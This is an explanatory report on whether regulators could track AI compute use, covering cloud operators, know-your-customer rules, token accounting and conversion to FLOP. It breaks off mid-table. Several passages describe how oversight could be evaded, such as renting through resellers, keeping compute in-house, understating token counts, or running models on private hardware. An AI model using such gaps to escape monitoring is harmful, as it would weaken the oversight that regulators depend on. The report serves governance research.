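# Limits of centrally monitoring compute use across AI deployments

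## What compute reports contain and who holds them

Compute monitoring means overseeing artificial intelligence by tracking the computing power, or compute, that AI systems use. Compute comes from specialised chips that companies install by the thousand in data centres, and a government can count chips and find buildings more easily than it can inspect software. Most existing rules concern the training of large models and apply above a size threshold. However, a large part of the world's compute is used to run finished models for customers, in a great many separate products. Whether a regulator could learn how much compute each product uses depends first on which records exist and who holds them.

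### Terms and units

Training is the computation that produces a model or adjusts it further. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model to produce an answer, an image or code. A deployment is the use of a model in one product, service or internal process, so a model that runs in a bank's customer chat, a hospital's note-taking tool and a newspaper's search box has three deployments. Allocation is the division of a stock of compute among users, kinds of work and deployments over some period.

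The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s (operations per second) measures speed. Running a language model, called inference, takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it reads and writes. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and handles 500 tokens needs about 2 × 100 billion × 500 operations, or 100 trillion. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives a matching figure for a chatbot reply. It puts the training of a recent frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, at around 10²⁶ operations, equivalent to a trillion such replies.

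Cloud companies mostly sell compute by the chip-hour, which is one AI chip in use for one hour. Analysts often convert other chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H100. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, lists the H100's top speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so one H100-hour is at most about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations. Real workloads reach only a share of that maximum, and engineers call this share utilisation. US export rules use another measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

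These units can't be converted into one another without further information. TPP measures what a chip could do when it was sold, while chip-hours measure how long someone held it. Converting either to FLOP, the work actually done, requires knowing the chip's utilisation, but the line on the invoice is the same whether a customer runs the chip at 20% or 60% of its top speed.

### Why governments look at compute

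The argument for monitoring compute rather than another ingredient of AI goes back to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. They compare compute with data, algorithms and trained models, all of which people can copy and share at almost no cost. Compute, by contrast, is detectable, because large-scale AI needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity in one place. It is excludable, because a chip's owner can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable, because people can easily measure, report and verify it. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with a handful of firms dominating chip design, lithography machines and fabrication. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* repeats the argument and adds that one manufacturer,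 TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

Sastry and colleagues apply detectability to large-scale deployment as well as to training, and as far as it goes this seems right. A fleet of 100,000 chips that answers customers' questions is no easier to hide than one that trains a model. But detectability, excludability and concentration are properties of hardware, and a regulator who finds the fleet has found a fleet, not the thousands of deployments that share it. Quantifiability has to do the rest of the work, and a count of operations is the same whatever the operations were for. (Sastry and colleagues also write of "allocation", by which they mean a government's power to steer which AI systems get built. That is a different matter from knowing where compute goes.)

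### The records behind one request

Suppose an employee of a property company asks the assistant built into a document program to summarise a lease. The application firm, which makes the program, logs the customer, the employee, the feature and the time, and often the text. It sends the text to a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The provider logs the account, the model version and the number of tokens in and out, and charges by the token. The account belongs to the application firm, so the property company and the lease appear in the provider's records only if the text names them and the provider keeps the text.

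On the provider's servers, a large model runs across several chips that process many requests at once, so no meter measures the chip time used by the lease summary alone. The provider can divide chip-hours by tokens and assign the request an average share, which is good enough for setting prices.

The provider usually doesn't own the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The cloud operator records how many chips a customer held, at which site and for how long. At an assumed utilisation of 20%, an H100 could produce about 14,000 replies of Ostrovsky's size in an hour, and the cloud operator would record them all as one chip-hour.

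The data-centre operator, often the same company, meters electricity. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* estimates a median of 0.31 watt-hours for a query to a frontier model, and over ten times as much for long reasoning or for agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. A site that draws 1,000 megawatts for an hour therefore uses roughly the energy of 3 billion median queries, or of fewer than 350 million long ones. It could also use that energy entirely for training, without serving any customers. Even tamper-proof meters on individual chips could not show what the chips were computing, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes. Each chip also has counters for load, temperature and power, which the operator's software reads every few seconds to catch faults.

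Practice varies by contract and company, but the records typically look like this:

| Party | What it records | Unit | Finest detail | When the record exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application firm | User, product, feature, often the text | Requests | One request | At once |
| Model provider | Account, model, length of text | Tokens | One request, by account | At once, with a monthly bill |
| Cloud operator | Customer, chip type, site | Chip-hours | One server, by customer | Within hours, with a monthly invoice |
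| Data-centre operator | Electricity by rack, hall or site | Kilowatt-hours | One rack | Within minutes, with a monthly utility bill |
| Chip | Load, temperature, power | Per cent, watts | One chip, every few seconds | At once |

The most finely timed records are the chip's counters, which change by the second but contain nothing about what the computation is for. The application firm knows the most about the use but has no record of compute, only of how many requests it sent and what it paid. The cloud operator has records of compute but not of what it is used for. Only the model provider has some information about both, because it records tokens by account as well as chip-hours. Each account represents a customer, however, and a customer may run one deployment or fifty.

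Outsiders get their information from the far end of this chain. Epoch AI draws on chip makers' sales, satellite images, leaked memos and remarks by finance chiefs to estimate who uses how much compute. OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its capacity over time, and it gave only three year-end figures, measured in gigawatts of power: 0.2 for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and 1.9 for 2025.

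Companies also account for compute differently. Cloud companies sell access to other firms' models on their own servers. Anthropic pays for the compute used in these sales of its models and books all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI booked 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting and estimates that this choice may change its compute estimates for them by 10–25%. If a regulator asked both developers only for their total compute, Anthropic's answer would probably include the compute used in these sales and OpenAI's would probably exclude it.

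### Four questions

A regulator who wants to "track compute" may be asking any of four things:

1. How much compute exists?
2. Who controls it?
3. What kind of work does it do?
4. Which deployment does it serve?

The public evidence gets thinner down the list.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Some had not yet been installed. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running, and if it takes two, about 12 million. Counting compute site by site is harder. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the three largest as of November 2026 as Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle in Indiana at about 1,037 megawatts, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. For comparison, the city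 of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time, so New Carlisle's capacity is probably between 740 and 1,450 megawatts. *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis of the same dataset, reports that the search for individual sites had located only 26% of the world's AI capacity by March 2026. These uncertainties are large, but more inspection would reduce them because compute capacity is a physical quantity.

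Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. But ownership is a poor guide to who uses the compute. SpaceXAI, for example, has agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that Google's own AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide because Google does not publish how it divides its chips between the laboratory, cloud customers and uses such as advertising. Epoch AI based the estimate on a finance chief's remark that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business, and on what it admits was a good deal of guesswork. The five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, and even less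 is public about who used the rest.

Estimates of the split between training and inference disagree, partly because they measure different things. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) puts training at nearly 70% of AI data-centre capacity in the recent past. The market-research firm Futurum (2026) puts it at 41.4% of spending on AI platform infrastructure in 2025, down from 73.9% in 2022. A newsletter, *The IEA Weighs in*, quotes the International Energy Agency (IEA) as saying that energy use has "shifted decisively from training to inference". The firmest estimate, from Epoch AI, covers only OpenAI. About half of the company's compute in 2025 went to research and development, which includes training, and half to inference. Research had a higher share the year before. These figures exclude inference on Microsoft's servers, which could add up to a quarter to OpenAI's total and turn an even split into 60%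 inference and 40% research. At Anthropic, research and training took the majority in 2025. Overall, the evidence supports little more than a roughly even split, with inference's share growing.

The categories are also becoming harder to separate. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, which is inference, and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a four-week reinforcement learning campaign on about 10,500 chips, in which 3.9 to 5.4 chips ran the model for every chip that updated it, so about 80% or more of the chips in a training run were doing inference. Research and development also includes much more than training the models that companies release. Epoch AI found that final training runs used a minority of research compute at all three companies it could check.

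A developer can know how many chips a team used each hour without having a reliable label for what the team was doing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes that companies report how they distribute their compute, expects them to track it carefully to manage costs, and says the main difficulty is sorting it by use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) finds that laboratories "do not yet keep the accounts an audit would need". It gives the example of Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety, which is based on one week of best-effort labels.

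Almost no data is available on how much compute each AI deployment uses. ChatGPT had roughly 1 billion weekly users in June 2026, up from 50 million in 2023, according to Ostrovsky, but user counts don't measure compute, because one long agentic task can use more than ten times the energy of a short question. The IEA states in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that there are no comprehensive statistics on how often or how deeply people use AI. Epoch AI's estimates break compute down only as far as the developer. Even the breakdown in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which assumes a company's cooperation, separates pre-training, post-training, evaluation and internal use but puts all external deployment into a single category.

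Proposals for central monitoring differ mainly in which of these records a regulator would collect. Reporting through compute providers would require cloud and data-centre operators to identify their large customers and report what those customers use. Direct metering would require model providers and the firms that deploy models to measure usage in each deployment. Compute accounting would measure total capacity and require its holders to declare uses that add up to what the chips could have delivered. Sceptics argue that no central body can track how compute is allocated, because the relevant knowledge is scattered among too many parties, it changes too quickly, and some of it never leaves private hardware.

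## The case for tracking compute through cloud and data-centre operators

Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a regulator who goes to the chips' owners has a short list of firms to contact. No comparable list of AI deployments exists, and a software firm can start a new deployment in an afternoon, while a large data centre takes months or years to build.

These firms also keep most of the necessary records already, because they charge by the chip-hour. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) reviewed what operators collect and judged that customers would find billing data very hard or impossible to falsify. That seems right, since a customer renting 10,000 chips can hardly persuade their owner that it has only 2,000, though it can lie about what it does with them. Operators can get these figures without reading the customer's code or data, which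 matters to developers whose models are trade secrets.

Governments have used private firms to monitor and restrict customers before. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse boarding to some of them, and banks report suspicious payments. Far fewer firms can host frontier AI than can open a bank account, so a similar system for compute ought to be easier to run.

### A know-your-customer scheme

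"Know your customer" rules require banks to establish who their clients are before serving them. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed the same duty for firms that provide AI compute. They wanted to close two gaps: US export rules stopped Chinese organisations from buying the most advanced chips but let them rent the same chips through the cloud, and the US government had no routine way of finding out who was training the most capable models. They also thought cloud access was easier to control than chip exports, because an operator can cut off a customer at any time but an exporter can't recall a chip.

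The duty would cover customers whose use passed a threshold measured in FLOP. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting it at the compute used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and revising it as training methods improved. For each customer above the threshold, the operator would collect proof of incorporation, the names of the directors and ultimate owners, and a broad statement of what the compute was for. The operator would check these details against government registers and watch for use that did not fit the stated purpose.

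The operator would keep most of this information and tell the government only about customers who matched a "high-risk" profile, such as a company on the US Entity List (foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain US goods), one whose funding is unclear, or one that asks for far more compute than current leading models need. The scheme would therefore not give a regulator a breakdown of compute across all large customers. Egan and Heim also left inference out of its scope, although they thought oversight of deployment might follow later.

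In December 2023, Heim and Egan returned to the subject in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Department of Commerce that estimated how few customers the scheme would affect. ("Infrastructure as a service" means renting out computing hardware.) A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days and would cost about $350 million at the prices of the time. They counted fewer than a dozen organisations that trained at that scale. Banks, by contrast, have to check every customer. Heim and Egan cite an estimate from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a data company, that complying with financial-crime rules cost financial institutions in the US and Canada $56.7 billion in 2022.

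### Four roles for operators

Heim and colleagues widened the proposal in 2024. They gave operators four roles and assessed whether existing technology would support each of them:

| Role | What the operator does | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models and data from theft | Good enough against opportunists, too weak against state-backed hackers |
| Record keeper | Keeps data on customers and their compute use | High, since operators already do this |
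| Verifier | Checks identity, amount of compute and broad kind of work | Likely for large customers, but not for details such as the training data |
| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off customers who break the rules | High for a whole account, not possible for one model without seeing code or data |

Record keeping and verification, the second and third roles, bear most directly on allocation. Record keeping only requires the operator to store data its systems already produce, while verification requires it to compare those records with the customer's claims. For example, if a developer claims to have trained several small models and no large one, the operator can check whether the pattern of use fits.

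Heim and colleagues keep both roles separate from reporting. In many cases they would have operators keep the records until a regulator had legal grounds to ask for them, and give the government anonymised totals for general policy. The feasibility ratings are based on published privacy policies, research on data-centre workloads and six interviews with operators, not on a trial, so they show what operators could plausibly do.

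### From chip-hours to a report

Suppose that a developer wants 10,000 chips for 30 days and that the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the know-your-customer scheme, events would run roughly as follows:

1. The developer negotiates with the operator's sales staff. Heim and Egan wrote in 2023 that any order above 512 AI chips usually required this, so the operator would know about a large customer before the work began.
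2. The operator identifies the company and its owners, and the developer states its purpose.
3. As the work runs, the operator counts chip-hours and converts them to FLOP.
4. Warnings go off when the running total reaches set fractions of the threshold. Egan and Heim suggest 50% and 80%.
5. At the threshold, the operator must have completed the identity check. If it has not, it ends the customer's access.
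6. If the customer matches a high-risk profile, the operator reports it to the government, which can order the operator to pause or stop the service.

The conversion in the third step uses a simple formula:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds. If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and the work achieves 40% of it, the total is

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

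On these assumptions, the first warning comes on day 15, the second on day 24, and the developer crosses the line on day 29. The operator's bill records the number of chips, their type and the time, but not their utilisation. It would show the same 7.2 million chip-hours whether the job used 0.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at 20% utilisation, or 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at 50%. The developer crosses the line only if utilisation averages more than about 38.6%.

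Peak speed is uncertain too. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers but is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and the bill doesn't show which the customer's software used. Even specialists convert between chip-hours and FLOP differently. Heim and Egan's figures equate 10²⁶ FLOP with about 69 million H100-hours, at 40% utilisation. A few months later, Heim and colleagues gave figures that come to about 130 million, at 34%. The lower utilisation explains only about a fifth of the gap. A law that relied on chip-hours would therefore have to specify the conversion, or two honest operators could report the same job on different sides of the threshold.

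The bill also covers all the compute the customer used, whereas a training threshold applies to one model. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as training it, because developers run many trials. If so, a bill for 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP might include a training run of only 0.25 to 0.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Billing records are better at ruling customers out. Even at full speed, a chip of this kind delivers 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour with 16-bit numbers, so a customer with fewer than 2.8 million chip-hours cannot have reached 10²⁵. With 8-bit numbers, the limit falls to 1.4 million. Egan and Heim expect nearly all customers to fall far below the threshold or far above it, and for those customers the bill is enough to tell which. That was a reasonable expectation for a threshold near the frontier of the time, but a job at 10²⁵ FLOP would have cost about $36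 million at their price of $5 per chip-hour, and many more companies can afford that than can afford $350 million.

In close cases the operator could measure utilisation instead of assuming it. Chips count the operations they perform, and Heim and colleagues found that some operators already collect such data. Customers could change their software to distort the readings, though this would probably slow their workloads. An accurate measurement would show how many operations the chips performed, but the operator would still have to infer from power and network patterns whether those operations trained a model or served users.

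### Regional totals below the threshold

The scheme leaves the government with little information about customers below the threshold, who are the great majority. Heim and Egan proposed to fill part of this gap by having cloud companies tell the Department of Commerce every six months how much AI compute they had contracted to each region of the world. A sharp rise in small contracts from China might mean that developers there were splitting large jobs to avoid reports, or sending minor work abroad to free their own chips for training. The companies probably track sales by region already, so reporting them would cost little.

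Public regional figures are poor, so better ones would be useful. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026), a chip industry newsletter, quotes a RAND report that puts operational capacity at the start of 2026 at about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 123,000 in Europe. Epoch AI's worldwide estimate for almost the same date was 12 to 16 million. Most of the world's AI chips are very unlikely to be outside the United States and Europe, so either one estimate is badly wrong or the two count different things. Heim and Egan's totals would replace some guesswork with contracted amounts, but they would not resolve the discrepancy, because a customer in one region can rent chips in another.

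Regional totals would reveal little about individual customers. A total of 7.2 million chip-hours could come from one developer using 10,000 chips for a month, or from 1,000 companies using 10 chips each over the same month. Contracts also record what customers have booked, which may be more than they use.

### Operators that develop their own AI

A cloud bill is reliable partly because two companies have to agree on it. If the operator overstates the chip-hours, the customer complains, and if it understates them, it loses money. When Google trains a model on its own chips, there is no outside customer to object. Google may track its chip-hours carefully, but it keeps the records itself and might want to hide something.

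Egan and Heim wanted to keep the definition of a compute provider broad enough to include in-house use, but they left the details to later research and thought the government would probably need new legal authority. Heim and colleagues were firmer, arguing that a company should not escape the rules by calling its use internal or by failing to list itself as a customer. They saw unusually strong incentives for false reporting where the operator and the developer are the same firm or close partners, and suggested outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and perhaps licences for operators. A register of chip sales would let inspectors compare the chips a company had bought with the clusters it declared.

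These measures would make it harder to hide a data centre. They would do less to show how much of a declared data centre's compute each internal project used, because there is no second set of accounts to compare with the company's own. The objection therefore largely holds for self-supplied compute, and Google and Meta are among the five biggest owners.

The case for tracking rented compute through its operators has become stronger since 2024. Heim and colleagues gave OpenAI and Microsoft, and Anthropic and Amazon, as examples of close partners. OpenAI now also rents from firms such as Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic has agreed to rent a whole data centre from SpaceXAI, a direct competitor. A competitor has little reason to lie for its tenant, but it does have a reason to study the tenant's usage, which a reporting law would have to address. When a developer rents from several operators,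 none of them sees its total use, so someone has to match customers across operators and add up their use.

### Resellers

Some customers rent chips to rent them out again. The operator then has an accurate record of the reseller but may have no record of the reseller's customers.

Even a direct record may not reach the government. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon Web Services. In an article quoted by Chip Briefing, the researcher Michelle Nie writes that this became known only when Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. Somebody must have charged for those chip-hours, so a record of the use existed. When Egan and Heim wrote, US cloud companies had no duty to verify customers' identities before renting them advanced AI chips.

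Their scheme would have operators investigate subtenants "where relevant". The US government later proposed a more definite duty, requiring foreign resellers of US cloud services to verify their own foreign customers, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*. The US rule of November 2026 also covers access through intermediaries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that suppliers are presumed to know of a prohibited use if a data centre withholds information about its customers.

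This last measure seems the most promising, because it leaves every firm in the chain worse off if it fails to disclose. But it works better for identifying customers than for tracking how much compute they use. A reseller can hand over a customer list once and update it occasionally, whereas each customer's compute use changes all the time. Resellers also have a commercial reason to resist, since an operator that learned who their customers were could offer to serve them directly. Reporting to the regulator instead of the operator would avoid this problem, but the regulator would then have many more firms to supervise.

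### Model providers with millions of users

Model providers raise a different difficulty because they sell their models' outputs rather than access to chips. A cloud operator's records list OpenAI as one customer, no matter how many businesses use its models.

If the same 10,000 chips served a chatbot for 30 days at 20% utilisation, they would perform about 0.5 × 10²⁵ operations. At 100 trillion operations per reply, the figure used earlier for a typical chatbot answer, that is about 50 billion replies. The operator's bill would show the same 7.2 million chip-hours whether those replies came from one popular app or from the products of 100,000 companies.

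The proposals were not presented as a solution to this. Heim and colleagues exclude services that sell access to ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, though they add that the four roles could help if governments wanted to regulate such services. The exclusion makes sense for their main purpose of finding the few companies at the frontier, because a company that rents 100,000 chips is worth a regulator's attention whatever its customers do.

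The operator's total may also be useful without a breakdown. Heim and colleagues point out that inference compute is related to how many copies of a model are running and how fast they work. If a regulator feared that a particular model could cause harm at scale, a sudden tenfold rise in its provider's inference compute would be worth knowing about. But the total would not reveal whether the extra compute went to hospitals, to advertising or to one customer's fraud scheme. The operator also could not act against that one customer without cutting off the model provider's whole account and every deployment that depends on it.

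To go further, a regulator would have to extend the reporting duty to the model provider, which can at least count tokens by account. The operator's chip-hours would then be a sensible check on the provider's figures, but the provider would supply the information about deployments.

### Proposals and rules since 2024

Governments have taken up the identity checks more readily than the reporting of compute use. The main US measures deal with foreign customers, because they grew out of concerns about export controls and cyberattacks. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, went further by requiring owners of clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers, to report the clusters' location and total computing power. The requirement covered in-house clusters as well as rented ones. President Trump revoked the order in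 January 2025.

The Department of Commerce published its proposed rule under that order in January 2024. It would have required US cloud companies to run customer identification programmes and report when foreign customers used their services to train large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025. In January 2025, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added an item for cloud infrastructure providers to the official list of "red flags" in export transactions. BIS never enforced that rule and has since withdrawn it.

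In its place, the Trump administration has attached conditions to individual export decisions. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes "rigorous security and reporting requirements" in licences for certain Middle Eastern countries, and customer checks as a condition for some chip exports to China. Because these conditions vary from deal to deal, the resulting reports may not give a consistent picture.

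Congress has also been working on the rental gap. By July 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls on chips to their use through the cloud, and the Senate was considering it. The November 2026 rule, which took effect before the end of that year, addresses much of the same gap for data centres abroad. To follow it, an operator needs to know whether a customer has a Chinese parent company and how much computing capacity the customer can access, but not how the customer divides that capacity among its products.

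## The case for metering AI deployments directly

A cloud operator's records identify the company that rents the chips, but not that company's customers. If the company is a model provider, its billing records include a token count and an account for every request. A regulator could ask for these counts without anyone installing new equipment and without seeing what the customers wrote.

The counts can also get closer to single deployments than any other record of compute. An account may cover several products, but providers let customers divide it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of twenty ways of governing AI models in use, notes that providers control access by organisation, by project, and by API key (a code that the customer's software sends with each request). If a law required a separate key for each deployment, the provider's existing meter could total each one separately.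 A bank with a customer chatbot, a fraud checker and a coding tool would have three keys and three totals. The bank could still run two products through one key, so someone would have to check occasionally that each key served only one deployment.

Rules focus on training because more training compute has generally produced more capable models. Inference should also be counted because a model can do better by using more compute to answer. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. *The Inference Gap*, a poster by Caparelli Piochi at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reports that an earlier model, DeepSeek-R1, matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. That is about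 a third of the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The Act's threshold counts only training compute, as did the one in the revoked US order.

### What a token count includes

A provider can't bill fairly from a single total, because different kinds of tokens need different amounts of computation. Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The user may see only a summary of it, or nothing, but the model computes each reasoning token just as it computes each answer token.

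Tokens read from a cache, by contrast, need little new computation. A company's chatbot might begin every request with the same 20,000 tokens of instructions. The provider can process them once, store the intermediate results, and reuse those results for the next request. Ansari found that Anthropic returns separate counts for input, tokens written to the cache, tokens read from the cache, output, and the reasoning within the output.

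Suppose that a customer asks the chatbot a 500-token question, and the model reasons for 3,000 tokens and answers in 300. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, the choice of tokens to count changes the estimate of compute about thirtyfold:

| Tokens counted | Number | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 800 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| The same, plus reasoning | 3,800 | 7.6 × 10¹⁴ |
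| The same, plus cached instructions | 23,800 | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ |

The middle row is closest to the work done. If a rule required providers to report "tokens" without further definition, two honest providers could choose different rows.

Hidden reasoning also makes bills harder to check. Customers can count the tokens in the text they sent and received, but Ansari notes that OpenAI shows only summaries of its models' reasoning, so its customers have to trust its count of reasoning tokens. For a provider's own products, such as the free version of ChatGPT, there may be no bill to check.

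### What providers can already measure

Ansari sorted the twenty mechanisms into six for monitoring, seven for verification (showing that the monitoring data is true) and seven for enforcement, and rated each on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means a major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially. "Near-term" means the technology exists but needs two or three years of integration. "Requires R&D" means important parts are five to ten years away, and "speculative" means the mechanism is only an academic idea. The evidence comes from documentation, as of May 2026, for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and, in less detail, Amazon's Bedrock.

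Fifteen of the twenty came out as currently deployable, including four of the six monitoring mechanisms:

| Monitoring mechanism | What it records | Rating | Offered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token accounting | Tokens in and out, by request | Currently deployable | All four |
| Workload classification | Which parts of the model a request activates | Near-term | None |
| Reasoning and cache accounting | Reasoning tokens and reused input | Currently deployable | All four |
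| Location monitoring | The region that receives and routes a request | Currently deployable | Three, in part |
| Identity and request tracing | The account behind a request | Currently deployable | All four, in varying depth |
| Power and cost monitoring | Energy and cost of a request | Speculative | None |

Workload classification relies on a common design in which a model consists of many specialised parts, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. Which experts the model uses could suggest whether a deployment mostly writes code or recalls facts. These models produce this data whenever they run, but no provider passes it on. Power monitoring is rated low for a similar reason. Data centres have the meters, but none of the four services reports the energy used by each request.

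"Deployable" here means only that a company has built something similar for its own purposes, usually billing or preventing abuse. Location monitoring, for example, records where a request enters the provider's network, which may not be where the chips are. Identity tracing confirms who holds the account but falls short of the know-your-customer checks that Egan and Heim proposed.

The method is also limited because one person assigned all the ratings. A second rater repeated seven of the twenty, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. The weighted agreement score (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) is 0.74, but the unweighted score is only 0.53. With so few items, one changed rating would move the weighted score by about 0.13. Ansari also searched the documentation by keyword instead of reading it in full. These limits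 cast little doubt on the token-accounting rating, since anyone can look up whether a provider returns token counts.

His ratings of how well each mechanism would resist someone trying to defeat it are less reliable, because nobody repeated them. He considered four kinds of adversary (the model's developer, the deployer that serves it, the user, and someone who retrains it) at three levels of capability. Against a highly capable state acting as deployer, he rated seventeen of the twenty mechanisms inadequate and none adequate. Such a state could run models on its own infrastructure, where no commercial provider's meter would record the use. The same gap exists on a smaller scale when anyone runs an openly released model on private hardware.

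For ordinary regulation, a more important result is that token accounting gets no "adequate" rating against a dishonest deployer at any level of capability. Identity tracing is the only monitoring mechanism that gets one, and only against the least capable deployers. The result for token accounting is plausible because the company that runs the meter also writes the report. However, a provider that understated its tokens to the regulator would need separate figures for billing customers and planning capacity, and an auditor could compare the two sets. The case for direct metering is therefore good for commercial providers that face audits, but weak for anyone else.

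### From tokens to FLOP

Written as a formula, the rule of thumb of two operations per parameter per token is

compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens.

Active parameters are those the model uses for a given token, which may be a small fraction of the total in a mixture-of-experts model. The factor of two reflects the one multiplication and one addition that each active parameter takes part in. The rule works well for a single model because a language model uses the same amount of computation for an easy token as for a hard one, as Du, Han and colleagues point out in *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026).

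Long inputs make the rule less accurate. For each new token, the model also compares it with the text that came before, and this work grows with the length of that text. The formula in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) is

compute per token ≈ 2N + 2 × layers × context length × attention width,

where N is the number of parameters, the layers are the model's successive processing stages, and the attention width is the size of the lists of numbers it uses for the comparison. In a model of standard proportions, the second term is small as long as the context is much shorter than twelve times the model's width. A model with a width of 10,000 would reach that point at 120,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, and each token would then cost roughly twice what the rule of thumb predicts. Some newer designs reduce this extra work, so the correction also depends on the model.

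Adding token counts from different models doesn't give a reliable measure of compute, because the models differ in size. The Qwen2.5 models that Du and colleagues tested range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb of 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a token from the largest takes 144 times as much compute as one from the smallest. If one deployment handles a trillion tokens on the small model and another handles a trillion on the large one, they use about 10²¹ and 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP respectively. Their combined count of 2 trillion tokens would be the same if both had used the small model.

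Second, model families split text into tokens differently, so the same contract might be 9,000 tokens in one family and 11,000 in another. Du and colleagues had to match tokens to whole words before they could compare families. Images and audio make comparison even harder, and OpenAI sets some of its usage limits in images or minutes of audio.

Converting each model's tokens to FLOP before adding them solves the first problem. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2025), an experiment with pairs of cooperating models of 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters, multiplies each model's tokens by twice its own parameter count and sums the results. This also solves the second problem, because each count stays in that model's own tokens until it is converted. A deployment that uses five models would need five token counts and five conversion factors.

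Even a single model name on a bill may stand for several models. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them together, which saves time but uses computation on drafts that the large model rejects and the customer never receives. In routing, the provider sends easy work to a small model. On three benchmarks, Du and colleagues found that a 0.5-billion-parameter model could predict 92–95% of the tokens in answers written by a 72-billion-parameter one when given the correct preceding text. If a provider could use the small model for 93% of tokens and the large one for the rest, the average token would take about a thirteenth as much computation as with the large model alone. Real providers can't save that much, because they don't know in advance which tokens the small model will get right, and its errors build up when it writes on its own. But any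 routing makes the conversion factor from tokens to computation an average that only the provider can calculate and that changes whenever the provider adjusts its system.

### Why a limit on inference needs a time window

At 10 trillion tokens a day, a model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 100 billion × 10 trillion operations, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. It passes 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's training threshold, in five days. Providers that handle fewer tokens take longer:

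| Service (100 billion active parameters) | Tokens a day | FLOP a day | Days to reach 10²⁵ | FLOP in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large provider | 10 trillion | 2 × 10²⁴ | 5 | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Medium-sized provider | 2 trillion | 4 × 10²³ | 25 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
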